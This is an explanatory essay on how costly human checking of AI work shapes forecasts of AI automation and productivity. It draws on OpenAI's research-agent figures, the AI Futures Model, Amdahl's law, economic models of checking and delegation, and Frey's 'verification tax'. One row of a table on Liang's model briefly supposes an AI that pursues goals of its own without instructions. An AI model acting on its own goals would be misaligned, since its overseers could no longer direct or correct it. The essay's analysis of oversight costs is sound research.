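Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing all of a company's programming, and the date depends partly on whether people may check its work. An AI that gets nine timetables in ten wrong can already help a school whose deputy head checks them, but an AI that replaces a whole department has nobody to catch its mistakes. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the time forecast by people who expect it within a few years.

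### What the milestones assume about checking

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated research intern, by its own measurements. OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results, so a system could meet this milestone however much checking its work needs.

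The agents still need human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These interventions could be one-line hints or an hour of debugging, and OpenAI doesn't report how long they took. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include many of the hardest to check.

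By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. If an agent produced as much in a day as a person, researchers who did nothing but check could keep up only if checking took less than 0.32 (1/3.1) of the time they would need to do the work themselves. Agents may work faster or slower than people, so the true limit could be quite different.

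OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Such a system could still need a lot of supervision, so OpenAI might reach this goal while people are still catching many of the AI's errors.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts how AI could automate its own development. It uses a stricter milestone, an *automated coder* that replaces the entire coding staff of a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers might notice when a bug produces strange results, but no programmer would be left to review the code.

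The forecasters predict the date by starting with METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. They extrapolate its growth and guess how long a horizon an automated coder would need. They then adjust for other influences, such as limits on computing power. They account for the need for reliability mainly in their guess about the required horizon.

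Suppose an AI is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. To complete eight-hour tasks 98% of the time, it needs a time horizon of

8 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.98) ≈ 274 hours

or about seven working weeks. With cheap checks, an eight-hour horizon might be enough, because people could throw away the half of the drafts that failed. The difference is about five doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, doing without checks adds about 20 months to the forecast, and if it doubles every seven months, about three years. Real failures are probably less regular than this.

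The AI Futures Project's next milestone is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which would make all human researchers obsolete. It would have to choose research directions and interpret experiments as well as the best person. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but failed at this kind of judgement.

Planned Obsolescence counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. No technical staff would be left to check the AI's work, but most benchmarks can be scored automatically with little effort. An AI could therefore pass this test while making mistakes that the benchmarks don't measure. Because benchmarks are easy to score, costly checks may also hold back AI research less than they hold back strategy advice.

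### How much can costly checks limit the total speedup?

Suppose 30% of working hours go to tasks like the Polish memo, which take as long to check as to do, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours then takes 30 + 70/10 = 37 hours, a speedup of 2.7 times. Even if the other tasks took no time, the 30 hours would remain, which limits the speedup to 3.3 times. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence.

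| Share of hours with costly checks | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 30% | 2.7× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

The limit holds only while people keep checking. If they accepted half of the hard-to-check drafts without looking, and AI did those ten times faster too, the 100 hours would shrink to 15 + 85/10 = 23.5, a speedup of 4.3. If they stopped checking those drafts entirely, all the work would be ten times faster. This calculation measures only hours, so a wrong memo counts as finished work.

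It also assumes that people want the same mix of work as before. If they kept spending 30 hours on the hard-to-check tasks and 70 on the rest, they would produce what used to take 730 hours, or 7.3 times as much. That helps only if the extra output is useful, and a school, for example, has no use for a second timetable.

Nobody has measured the 30%, and GDPval's average review time can't supply it.

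### Why companies might stop checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, doesn't assume that companies will insist on checking. Each task in its model has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of automating the task ÷ effective computing power

cost to check = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

Effective computing power includes the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. As it grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate, but people's checks don't become any cheaper. A company gains from automating a task when the first cost is below the human wage. It can afford to check when the second is below its checking budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. This gives four zones:

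| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The timetable is in the safe industrial zone. The memo is in the runaway risk zone, because AI can write it for almost nothing, but the shops' results, which are needed to check it, take years to come in.

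Catalini, Hui and Wu treat delay as a cost because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known, even if she spends little time checking. That makes sense for somebody who would have to pay for a mistake, but it greatly widens the gap between tasks. If the ground truth takes 15 minutes to learn for the timetable and three years for the memo about the shops, the memo costs about 105,000 times as much to check at the same wage and experience. In working time, a nine-hour check is only 36 times as long as a 15-minute one.

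More experience doesn't always make checking cheaper. An expert with twice the experience but three times the wage costs 50% more per check. In the model, people gain experience from routine work or simulated practice and gradually lose it without them. If AI took over half of the routine work and nobody practised instead, experience would eventually halve, and checks would cost twice as much at the same wage.

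The model's most important prediction is that companies will use unchecked work when they don't bear the full cost of its errors. Suppose checking a draft costs $400 and prevents an average of $1,000 of harm. A company that pays for all the harm will check. If it pays for only 30% and its customers bear the rest, checking would cost it $400 and save it $300, so it won't check. Making the company liable for enough of the harm would reverse that decision.

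Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI* that companies often ship AI-written code even though nobody can realistically review it all. At one software company that doubled its output, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes than before, though automated reviewers may have caught enough of the errors.

In their model, Catalini, Hui and Wu assume the two cost formulas, the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power. From these assumptions they derive that AI will eventually do every task more cheaply than people, but that experience, wages, delays and budgets will still limit the share of tasks people can afford to check. They only sketch the part where companies choose their own checking budgets, and they don't estimate how many real tasks fall into each zone.

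Another assumption in the model is that unchecked AI work adds nothing to useful output. If an AI wrote 1,000 memos that nobody checked and 990 were right, none would count. The conclusion that checking caps the value of AI therefore follows partly from this assumption.

### Does human effort shrink as AI improves?

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants and needs an explanation. Human effort is then

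(ν + v + c + d) × E

where v, c and d are the average effort per decision of checking the output, correcting it and dividing up the task. One unit is the effort of explaining one decision.

In Liang's simulations, a task with 1,000 decisions, 30% of them novel, takes about 840 units of effort with an ordinary agent and 360 with a much better one. Doubling the size of the task doubles the effort in both cases. Liang acknowledges that the simulations can't test the theory, because they use the theory's own assumptions.

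According to the formula, effort stops growing with the task only when all four terms reach zero. Liang calls this abrupt change his sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. The change matters less for forecasts than it seems. If the four terms added up to 0.001, effort would still be proportional to the task, but 1,000 decisions would take only one unit of effort. Forecasters need to know how quickly the total falls, which the model can't be used to predict.

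Liang lists five assumptions and explains how each could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Each decision is separate | One instruction settles many decisions |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The AI guesses some novel ones correctly |
| People have to inspect the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs replace the inspection |
| People know what they want from the start | They find out during the work, which adds effort, or the AI pursues goals of its own and needs no instructions |
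| The AI doesn't learn during the task | It learns the person's wishes as it works |

Liang thinks his theory is most likely to fail if a system can learn during the task. If the chance that a decision is novel is 1 for the first decision, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, a person would have to explain about 7.5 of 1,000 decisions and about 8.2 of 2,000. Doubling the task would therefore add less than one explanation. When Liang wrote in March 2026, he knew of no system that learned like this.

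Some goals need almost no explanation. Liang's example is giving an AI $10,000 and asking for an app that earns $100,000 a year. Anyone can check the earnings, but most people would also care whether the app was legal or would collapse after six months, and they might think of these conditions only when they saw the AI's plan. Similarly, the furniture company could ask for profitable shops in Poland and check the accounts three years later, but it would still want to know beforehand how much money it could lose.

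Liang applies the model to a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% is a chain of insights that each depend on the last, science can become at most ten times faster. This limit fits only the slow end of Amodei's estimate, though Liang thinks the two match, since a century in five years would need a speedup of 20. The limit also relies on the 90% figure, which is a guess, and on the assumption that insights keep coming at human speed. Liang notes that an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could do a year of such thinking in a few days.

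### Small improvements can change who does the work

Huang and colleagues model delegation as a single worker's choice between doing a task by hand, letting AI do it and checking the result, and letting AI do it without checking. She weighs the effort against the harm a mistake would do her.

Small changes in a worker's ability to find errors can have large effects on how much she delegates to AI. In one of the paper's illustrative examples, a fairly fast worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, while the AI gets 65% right. If her checking skill is just below a certain threshold, she does every task herself. Just above it, she gives every task to the AI and checks hard enough to catch about 35% of its mistakes. The share of correct work falls from 75% to about 74%, and she saves an eighth of her effort. The switch is complete because, in this model, if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating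 all of them is too. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual, because she can start with a very light check.

A more accurate AI can also lead to less accurate work. Suppose the same worker can't spot AI errors at all. Doing a task by hand takes her one unit of effort and gives a correct result 75% of the time, and she values a correct result 14 units more than a wrong one. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, delegating would lose her 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units to extra mistakes, which is more than the effort it saves, so she works by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, she would lose only 0.7 units, so she delegates everything, and accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. Her employer, which values a correct result at 26 units, loses 1.3 units to mistakes and gains only 0.3 from her reduced effort.

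People could therefore adopt AI widely before it is as accurate as they are, and a forecaster who expects them to wait for equal accuracy would predict too late a date for adoption. The switch would be less sudden across a whole economy than for a single worker, because workers differ in skill and would switch at different times. Huang and colleagues also show that workers may delegate only some of their tasks if relying heavily on AI has extra costs.

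They haven't tested these predictions, but they show how to fit the model to data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 patients from chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. That resembles the trade-off between accuracy and effort in the model, though a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

### Will checking hold productivity growth down?

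Carl Benedikt Frey argues in Social Europe that AI won't raise productivity growth even as much as computers did in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year. People could rely on a spreadsheet's arithmetic and simply work faster. AI can make plausible errors, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check its output, a burden Frey calls the "verification tax".

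He compares two experiments. In one, an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14% more productive, in a job with standard tasks whose results are easy to judge. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The contrast fits his argument, but the programming trial used tools from early 2025. Liang reports that METR tried to follow it up in 2026, but the results became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI.

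Frey also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of US productivity that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It had grown just 0.2% in a year. This shows that AI hadn't yet transformed the economy, but it doesn't show that checking was the reason, because many companies may have barely started to use AI.

Growth could be faster than during the computer boom even if 30% of working hours went to tasks that take as long to check as to do, and AI did not speed these up. If AI made the other 70% ten times faster, the overall speedup would be 2.7-fold, or about 5.1% a year over 20 years. But that 70% includes nursing and building work, so physical work may limit growth before checking does.

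Frey's argument is strongest in law, medicine and regulated finance, where somebody is accountable for mistakes and rules can require a check. He thinks companies could get more from AI if they had records of where claims came from and clear standards for checking them, but he expects these to develop more slowly than the models. Like Catalini, Hui and Wu, he worries that companies will hire fewer junior workers and later lack people who can check AI output.

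Elsewhere, the limit disappears once people trust AI without checking its work, as they often trust human advisers. Skipping the checks saves time overall if errors are rare enough, but for strategy it could take decades to show that they are. A company that waited for proof might not have it by the time most forecasts expect transformative AI.

While the furniture company's director spends nine hours on the Polish memo, a rival could accept AI memos on ten countries without waiting for such a check and start signing leases. If some of those memos are wrong, the rival may not find out for years. Until then it will look like the faster company, and its spending on new shops will count as economic activity in official statistics even if the shops never make a profit.
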